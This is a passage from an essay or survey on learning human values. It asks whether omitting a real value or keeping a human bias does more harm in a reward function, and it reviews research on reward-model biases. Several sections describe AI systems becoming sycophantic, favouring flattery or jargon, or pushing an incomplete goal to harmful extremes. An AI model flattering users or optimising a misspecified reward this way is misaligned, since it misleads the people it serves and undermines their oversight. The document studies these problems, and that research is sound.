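The third source of asymmetry helps Armstrong's case most. *On the fragility of values* describes a utility function with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, in which total utility equals the lowest component. A system with 100 units of effort should give one to each component, for a utility of 1. If the designer forgot autonomy, the system will divide the effort among the other 99. Each of those rises by about 1%, but autonomy stays at zero, and so does the person's utility. If the designer had instead added a useless component, each real one would have received 0.99 units, lowering utility by only 1%.

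The essay's own comparison is less balanced than this, because it removes a real value from inside the minimum but adds the error outside it, where the earlier calculation limits the damage. A bias inside the minimum can be ruinous too. If someone's horror of any risk became the 101st component and no outcome could raise it above zero, every outcome would score zero and the system would have no reason to prefer one to another. A commenter described a milder case, in which a system rejects enormous improvements to 999 components because they would slightly lower the remaining one.

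Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that some human values combine in this way. One example is boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing endlessly. A mind with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might pursue the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, and so feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out any one of several values would be enough to make the future worthless, though he doesn't think this is true of every value.

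A system might produce the missing value anyway. In discussing *On the fragility of values*, the same commenters gave the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large quantities without trying to. Perhaps autonomy is mostly a means to other things people want, and a system pursuing those would provide it. Yudkowsky answers, using the example of boredom, that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. They would not need the steady novelty that people want for its own sake.

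The examples make it plausible that variety multiplies the worth of other experiences instead of adding to it. They don't show how many values work like this, and Yudkowsky says the full defence relies on a large body of earlier essays. The examples also concern systems that push a single goal to its extreme and that nobody can correct.

### Values that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting values can be disastrous even when the values don't depend on each other in any special way. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A system receives a goal that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another. If the system settles on a final state, it will have reduced every omitted attribute to its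 minimum, because any resources still supporting one could have gone to an attribute in its goal.

In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a content recommendation platform has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. In their simulations, users benefited at first and then became worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the system maximised.

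The same example also shows how much harm a kept bias can do, which the theorem doesn't cover. A system that omits one of the four attributes achieves a total of 17.3. A system that includes all four but adds a useless fifth with the same weight achieves 17.9, so the two mistakes are nearly equally harmful. If the useless attribute has three times the weight of the others, the total falls to 11.1, which is worse than omitting two real attributes.

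The main theorem gives conditions under which an omission can make the person worse off without limit. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the first condition to hold. Suppose two needs share a fixed budget, x + y = 0, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each need becomes more urgent as it runs short. The best split is zero for each, with a utility of −2. If the system ignores y, utility drops to about −148 when y can fall to −5, and to about −22,000 when y can fall to −10.

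If the goal includes y again, along with a useless attribute that is worth 10 per unit and can't fall below zero, the system takes resources from both needs until another unit of either is also worth 10. Utility is then −20, however far the needs could have fallen. A real value with diminishing returns is therefore protected as long as it stays in the model, because each unit matters more as the value becomes scarce. This is a better reason for the asymmetry than the fragility of value in general. But diminishing returns give no protection against a bias with an enormous weight.

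The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if the system leaves every attribute the goal doesn't mention unchanged, or if the person regularly replaces the goal with one that mentions whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible outcome. So a simple reward function may be safe if people can keep revising it, but a system that has to leave other attributes unchanged still needs a description of the world that includes them.

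### What a learned model is likely to leave out

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that these arguments apply to models learned from data. Yudkowsky's examples leave out a whole component of human value, whereas a learning system is more likely to get many components slightly wrong. Grace compares human values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but only a child drawing from memory would leave the nose out. Systems that generate faces almost never do, although Grace once saw one produce a person with a face of neon green goo. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom.

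Grace adds that people already differ in their values, and that one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. A system whose errors were no larger than these differences might produce a future no worse than one shaped by another person. It is then an empirical question how closely a system must match human values, and Grace says nobody knows the answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that any error is fatal, and it works best for values that affect much of people's behaviour. People avoid monotony every day, so a system trained on their choices is unlikely to miss this preference. Rare wishes, such as keeping a promise to a dead friend, are easier to lose, especially under a penalty on complexity, which often removes a small term instead of shrinking it slightly. A learning system is unlikely to leave the nose off a face by accident, but a designer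 who demands a simple enough model makes a similar omission more likely.

The comparison with faces also leaves out optimisation. A face generator usually produces faces that resemble its training data. A system that maximises a reward function searches for the outcome with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the data. Small errors in the reward function that hardly matter for typical outcomes can determine which extreme outcome scores highest.

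### Biases that are expensive to keep

Some biases do harm by replacing a value. Suppose the person who would pay $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 really wants to save as many as possible. An assistant that copies their scope neglect will treat both rescues as worth $80. If one programme saves 2,000 birds for $70 and another saves 200,000 for $75, it will choose the first because it is cheaper. The person keeps an extra $5, but 198,000 fewer birds are saved. The loss grows as more birds are at stake, because the reward function doesn't increase with the number saved.

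In this case the designer has both kept a bias and lost a value. A model that preserves everything in a person's behaviour can still miss something they care about, because their behaviour may not reflect it.

Prejudice is harmful for a different reason. Suppose an employer scores job applicants out of 100, and an assistant has learned to deduct two points from every applicant from one ethnic group. The employer loses at most two points on each appointment, as the derivation predicts. But an applicant from that group who should have won by one point loses the job, and the employer's utility doesn't include that loss. Software that screens 10,000 applicants can also apply the prejudice every time, whereas a human interviewer might apply it erratically. The calculation is therefore of little use for judging a bias that harms other people, unless the person whose preferences the system is learning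 cares about them too.

### How errors about the person affect the reward function

The errors discussed so far are in the system's list of terms, but a mistake in the planner can also distort the reward function. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise did far more harm than replacing one known bias with another.

Hong and colleagues' test with real people was more encouraging. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players, then moved the assumed planner step by step from nearly perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the planner became more like the imitation.

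Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for measuring errors by the squared distance between reward functions. A reward function whose values are all tiny is very close to its exact opposite by that measure. They instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

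They proved that, by this measure, no planner that responds smoothly to rewards can guarantee a small error in the reward function, even if its predictions of behaviour are almost perfect. The Boltzmann model shows one reason. With β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 units chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Half a percentage point of error in the predicted behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversed preference could be a strong one, because a very careless person with a strong preference would produce the same data.

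Skalse and Abate also proved that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, the level at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus of 980 for entering a café, a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, and a penalty of 20 for each extra step spent inside. For someone who values the next step at 98% of the present one, entering and then leaving on the next step adds 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. Longer visits also add nothing, so these rewards have no effect on behaviour. For someone whose rate is 99%, the short visit adds −10. A system that wrongly assumes 98% could therefore include the bonus and penalties without fitting the person's behaviour any worse. If it then planned at the person's real rate of 99%, it would avoid a café they liked.

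Slight mistakes about the consequences of a person's actions have the same effect. A wrong β is harmless by this measure, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. Skalse and Abate's earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model tolerates some kinds of error, while an assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the landing game, the only unknown part of the reward function was the position of the pad, a single number. Skalse and Abate's strongest results allow almost any reward function, including one with huge bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed reward functions might avoid some of the problems, though the designer would have to make sure the true one was still allowed.

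*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers limited rewards to weighted sums of known features and let the system choose the settings in which it watched an expert. They proved that if the expert departs from the assumed planner, the extra loss is proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of optimal. In their experiments, choosing the settings well also reduced the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five. A simple reward function can therefore limit the harm from a mistaken planner, but it is less able to represent a value missing from the list of features.

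A system can also be wrong about what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit things a doctor could see at the time. A sensible treatment can then look like an error and may lead a system to infer misleading rewards. They calculate the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, a designer has reason to suspect that the record is incomplete before concluding that the doctor made a mistake.

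*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who misses a security flaw in some code. A reward function that favours such flaws can then fit the evaluator's ratings just as well as the true one does. In some cases, a system that knows exactly how the evaluator misreads the code can still work out what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did, but proposes learning directly how behaviour relates to rewards, without learning a planner first.

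### Acting on several models at once

A designer who is unsure whether something is a bias doesn't have to choose between keeping it and dropping it. Let p be the probability that it is a real preference. Dropping it costs p × L(omit) on average, and keeping it costs (1 − p) × L(keep), where the two Ls are the losses from each mistake. Keeping it is better when

p > L(keep) / (L(keep) + L(omit))

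If omitting a real value does nine times as much harm as keeping a bias, the designer should keep anything with more than a 10% chance of being a real value. This roughly puts a number on Armstrong's attitude.

Losing a value isn't always worse than keeping a bias by mistake. For the driver whose fear of flying had a weight of 6, against 4 for everything else, flying loses 4 if the fear is a real preference, and driving loses 8 if it is a bias. The assistant should choose driving only if it thinks the fear is more than two-thirds likely to be a real preference. Multiplying the weight of the fear by that probability gives the same answer, and this method extends easily to a model with hundreds of doubtful terms.

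When values depend on one another, even a slight chance that something matters can justify including it. In the example with a hundred components, giving autonomy its share of effort loses about 1% of the total value if autonomy doesn't matter and prevents the loss of all of it if autonomy does. The system should therefore include autonomy whenever the probability that it matters is above 1%.

Unlimited terms make the same method dangerous. For the person with a utility of √x + √y, suppose the system gives the doubtful third term, worth 1 per unit, a 1% chance of being real. The system spends nothing on that term when it has 100 units of resources, but it spends half of its resources there when it has 10,000, despite a 99% chance that this is a waste. A designer could prevent this by capping doubtful terms, but the cap might also limit a real value that deserved more.

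The designer still needs the probabilities and can't get them from behaviour alone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that even the most popular starting distribution over reward functions leads to biased predictions of how people behave. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) warns that a learner that fully trusts an expert who sometimes makes mistakes will update its beliefs using the wrong model. The learner should assign some probability to the expert being wrong.

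More feedback may not help if it is wrong in exactly the situations that matter. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies two possible reward functions that differ only in situations where feedback is unreliable. Suppose these make up 5% of all situations, and choosing by the wrong function loses 10 in each. If the feedback provides no information about which function is right, any system will lose at least 0.25 per decision on average under one of them.

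Asking the driver directly may be better than making either booking. If the fear is equally likely to be a preference or a bias, flying has an average loss of 2 and driving has an average loss of 4. A question that revealed which it was would be worth asking if the driver's time and annoyance added a loss of less than 2. But the assistant can ask it only because the model already includes the fear as a possible preference.

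## Whether trained reward models absorb human biases

If the overfitting objection is right, a flexible model that learns from enough choices will learn people's shared errors along with their preferences. The reward models behind chatbots are a good test of this because they are very flexible and learn from many thousands of comparisons. It is hard to tell which of the features they reward reflect human errors, so researchers have added known errors to the labels or asked people to compare answers that differ in only one respect.

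### Planting a bias in the labels

Horter and colleagues trained reward models on labels that were wrong more often than right. Their questions come from research on cognitive biases. One example is the Linda problem, which describes a woman who studied philosophy and protested against nuclear power, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

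The larger of Horter and colleagues' two datasets has about 29,000 questions and covers 29 biases. For each question, they treated the least biased answer as correct and simulated four labels, three of which favoured the most biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, starting from the open language model Mistral 7B, and used the reward model to train a chatbot. Then they asked the chatbot 2,900 new questions, ten times each.

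With the usual fixed β, this training reduced the chatbot's rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%. The chatbot was wrong more often than the labels, which were wrong in three cases out of four, because training pushes a chatbot towards whichever answer scores higher, even if the difference is small.

No fixed β could have prevented this. Let Δ be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. When three labels in four favour the biased answer, the Boltzmann model fits best at

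βΔ = −ln 3 ≈ −1.1

The biased answer leads by 1.1 units when β = 1 and by 11 when β = 0.1. Changing β changes the size of the gap but never reverses it. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, as well as random values, and accuracy collapsed every time.

Their own method gives each label its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias, and then

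β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger dataset, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.45 gets 0.18. With three biased labels for each correct one, the reward model ranks the correct answer first if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. Here it is about five times as large, so a modest difference in suspicion outweighs the majority.

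With this method, the chatbot gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed. The method also worked with other proportions of biased labels:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The top row shows that the improvement comes from the judge. With one biased label for each correct one, the labels cancel out, so the chatbot can't have learned from them which answer is better. The judge picked out the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, almost exactly how often the chatbot was right.

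Accuracy gains on individual biases also depended on how well the judge recognised the bias. The judge recognised 21 of the biases more than 85% of the time, and for each of these, accuracy rose by more than 80 points compared with a fixed β. On four others the judge was right less than 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and accuracy rose by a point at most. The judge also needed help, so Horter and colleagues gave it 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores wherever it consistently identified the wrong answer as the biased one. Someone therefore had to make a normative assumption about which answers were correct.

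Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores to test how much error the method could tolerate. Even when the noise cut the judge's accuracy to 57%, the adjusted values of β did slightly more good than harm on average. But the researchers calculated this from the values of β without training new models. A judge that shares the annotators' bias would be a bigger problem than a noisy one, because it would not flag the labels that most need scrutiny.

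The smaller dataset has 205 questions, only 21 of which were left for testing. The chatbot got 49.2% of these right, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horter and colleagues also tested on this dataset whether the judge should assess the annotator's answer or only the question. Assessing only the question left accuracy at 9.4%, no better than a fixed β, while assessing only the answer raised it to 54.6%. A correct answer to the Linda problem is an unusually informative label, and a system that discounts every label on a tricky question loses that information.

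These experiments support the overfitting objection for errors that most annotators share. They don't show how common such errors are, because Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators. Their questions also had answers that designers could reasonably call correct. But if the driver who fears flying preferred the answer that recommended driving, someone would have to judge whether that was a bias, which risks paternalism.

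### Length, flattery and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's, because most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For instance, a plain answer about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Other rewrites made answers longer, vaguer, more flattering or more like a list. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

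On average, the reward models ranked 39.4% of pairs differently from the majority of people. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half of pairs, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. The models also gave wordy answers a higher score more than half the time.

The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people about which answer to choose in roughly 41% of pairs. Three commercial chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as evaluators chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

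All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of its examples. Annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. But people did not show this preference for jargon in the rewritten pairs. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

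One explanation is that jargon tends to accompany expertise in ordinary answers. Annotators reward the expertise, and the reward model learns to score jargon highly too. If so, the model has acquired a preference that nobody had, rather than absorbing a human bias, much as Armstrong's procedure gave his imaginary robot a preference for some positions on the conveyor belt.

A slight bias in the labels can also become a strong one in the chatbot. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a 54.4% preference for the one with jargon corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18 when β = 1, yet a reward model with that gap ranks the jargon first every time. Standard training multiplies the chatbot's earlier probability of giving an answer by exp(strength × reward), where the strength depends on how far developers let the chatbot drift. If the two answers started out equally likely and the strength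 were 10, the chatbot would use jargon about 85% of the time.

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among its highest-scoring ones. The paper traces this to comparisons in which people favoured answers that went along with a false premise. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy in all of them, but far less in the four newer ones than in the oldest.

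There is less evidence about a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence among the biases researchers have found in reward models, but that doesn't show whether the models score a confident tone higher than people do.

Length is the hardest case to classify as a bias or a real preference. Longer answers win more often in collections of human comparisons, and a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail and sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer. It leaves open whether their preferences are independent of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both treated length as a bias, and the reward models lost a preference that annotators held. The models became less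 accurate overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues met a milder form of the same problem when they retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which an answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 points. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favoured these two features no more than people did, so the correction went too far. This is a reason to compare a model with people on each feature before deciding that the feature is a bias.

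### Where biases in moral advice come from

Some biases in finished chatbots are stronger than people's own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning that they usually recommended doing nothing.

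A second study of 474 participants found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer no however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer no when asked whether to report a colleague, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet. Both biases appeared again in a third study of 491 participants, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

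Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with no fine-tuning did not, nor did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

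This only partly fits the overfitting objection. Annotators who dislike action might pass on an omission bias, which training might then amplify. But people don't have the tendency to say no, so the models can't have copied it from them. The comparison also can't show which step of fine-tuning went wrong, because fine-tuning a chatbot involves more than a reward model and the comparison covered only one family of models.

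Some of the yes–no bias may have little to do with moral judgement. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that an answer of "no" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the printed order of options. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. The strongest apparent bias, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off, was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21, while the model had almost no tendency to reject the proposed action itself.

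GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, its answers hardly changed when Huang reversed the question, so an ordinary check would have found nothing wrong. Yet after Huang balanced the wording, labels and order, the model still leaned towards an affirmative verdict by 0.42 on the same scale. A designer who relied on the ordinary check would therefore have corrected the wrong model. As with anchoring and the driver's fear, correcting the error depends on describing it accurately.

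Other experiments trace models' biases to pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, before it is trained to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They used three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a separation score of 0.104, and grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The separation is weak, but the researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral.

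These findings conflict less with Cheung and colleagues' than they seem to. One of the 32 biases is letting the believability of a conclusion affect the judgement of a valid argument. OLMo's score on this bias went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after fine-tuning on its original data, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. So fine-tuning can bring out a barely visible bias whose direction was already determined by pretraining. However, some biases may appear without fine-tuning. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without it also favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher absolute rewards.

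Itzhak and colleagues studied language models that follow instructions, while Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked what, in one word, was the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

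Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Larger datasets reduced the final gap, and with about 100,000 comparisons or more it largely disappeared. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method preserves more of the original language model.

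Pretraining therefore works somewhat like an initial guess that enough evidence can usually correct, whereas more labels only reinforce an error in the labels. The influence of pretraining also weakens the idea that a reward model records what its annotators wanted, or even what they wrongly chose, because some of the model's values come from text the annotators never saw. Checking the annotators' labels for bias won't reveal those values.

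### Changing the reward model but not the labels

A proper test of the overfitting objection would involve training simple and flexible reward models on the same biased labels and comparing how much of the bias each absorbed. Few researchers have done this. The closest experiment is by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a rubric of 329 items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 of the items.

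Gaebler and colleagues compared this weighted sum with ordinary neural reward models on a task in which a chatbot recommends one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. To bias the labels, they took each preference that went against the stereotype and flipped it with a set probability. They trained both kinds of reward model on these labels, then used each to choose the answers on which to train a chatbot.

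As the planted bias grew, chatbots trained with neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs much more often, while the recommendations of chatbots trained with the rubric hardly changed. With neural reward models, the bias also spread to film recommendations, which had not been part of the training. Gaebler and colleagues found similar results in all three language models they tested.

This is the best evidence for keeping reward models simple, but the protection against bias comes from the coarse description of outcomes, not from the simple formula that combines the scores. The rubric has an item for treating similar people differently because of their sex, but no item for which sex benefits. The weighted sum can therefore penalise unequal treatment, but it has no direct way of rewarding answers that fit the stereotype.

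Another part of the same study shows that a formula as simple as a weighted sum of 89 scores can still absorb a bias if one of the scores measures it. The rubric includes an item for sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues asked each language model to rank answers according to Anthropic's document, which discourages sycophancy, and fitted the weights to those rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

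The weighted sum made the bias easy to see and correct. After the researchers changed the relevant weight by hand, the trained chatbots' ratings of poems, mathematical solutions and arguments depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. The researchers also tried fixing the sign of nearly every weight in advance, so that labels could determine how much a behaviour mattered but not whether it was good. Like modelling biases separately, this relies on designers to say which behaviours are errors.

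A rubric can leave out preferences just as easily as biases. If people want something that none of its items describe, the reward model will miss it, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that training might shift to behaviours outside the rubric. They checked how often the rubric agreed with leading neural reward models about which answers were better. On questions that set helpfulness against safety, the versions for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on other kinds of question. A disagreement could mean that the rubric left out either a bias or something people value, and agreement rates don't show which.

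Experiments that vary model size provide less evidence about the objection, and their results are mixed. *WorldPM* (2025) describes preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were better at spotting deceptive features in answers, but no better at predicting the subjective preferences of small groups of people. This counts against the simple prediction that bigger models will be more easily fooled by surface features. But the experiment can't show whether they also learned more of the forum users' shared biases, because nobody had planted a known bias in the data.

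Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models of three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, on identical labels. The possible gains grew with the amount of data in much the same way at every size, but these labels contained no errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and trained on the same data. Averages across the four can't show whether size made a difference.

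Studies of language models that aren't reward models disagree about size:

- *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models rose by 19.8% between the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% in the version with 540 billion.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found almost the reverse among small models that score how well text matches an image. Larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96, but they had probably also learned from more varied data.
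- *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) put 16 examples with a length bias into the prompts of models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models picked up the bias, but larger ones did not do so consistently more or less.

A reward model's size may be the wrong thing to vary. A rule such as "longer answers are better" needs only one parameter, so even a very small model can learn it. Shrinking the model would probably remove rare and subtle preferences long before it removed that rule. The overfitting objection is strongest for biases that take a lot of detail to describe, but the biases researchers have measured most often in reward models are among the simplest.

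### Learning from past decisions

Outside chatbots, too, a model that fits past behaviour can depart from what its designers want. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examines applications to a master's programme. Designers commonly use a language model to convert each application into a long list of numbers, then train a second model to predict how past evaluators rated it. The study found that such models can reproduce the evaluators' biases. Its alternative replaces the list of numbers with hundreds of items that experts consider relevant, such as courses, grades and work experience. Models that used these items selected students who were highly qualified and demographically diverse.

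Gaebler and colleagues mention a similar case from health care, in which a system predicted how much patients would cost and hospitals treated the predictions as a measure of how much care those patients needed. This led to a racial disparity in who received medical resources. More cost data would have improved the predictions without making cost a better measure of need.

Both cases show that a better fit to the data can make a model worse at its real task. But they concern decisions that institutions made about other people, so they don't show how far a system departs from what its users say they want when it learns from those users' behaviour, as a system that ranks posts by clicks does.

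The keyboard buyer is an example, because their offers move towards the last number they heard. A model that ignores that number will overestimate the keyboard's $25 value by about $6 every time. A model that includes it will predict the offers much better, but its predictions will range from about $19 to $43 and typically miss the true value by about $9.50. Leaving out the number therefore improves the estimate of what the buyer wants but makes the predictions of their offers worse. If the feature had been how quiet the keys were, and the buyer cared about noise, leaving it out would have made both the estimate and the predictions worse.
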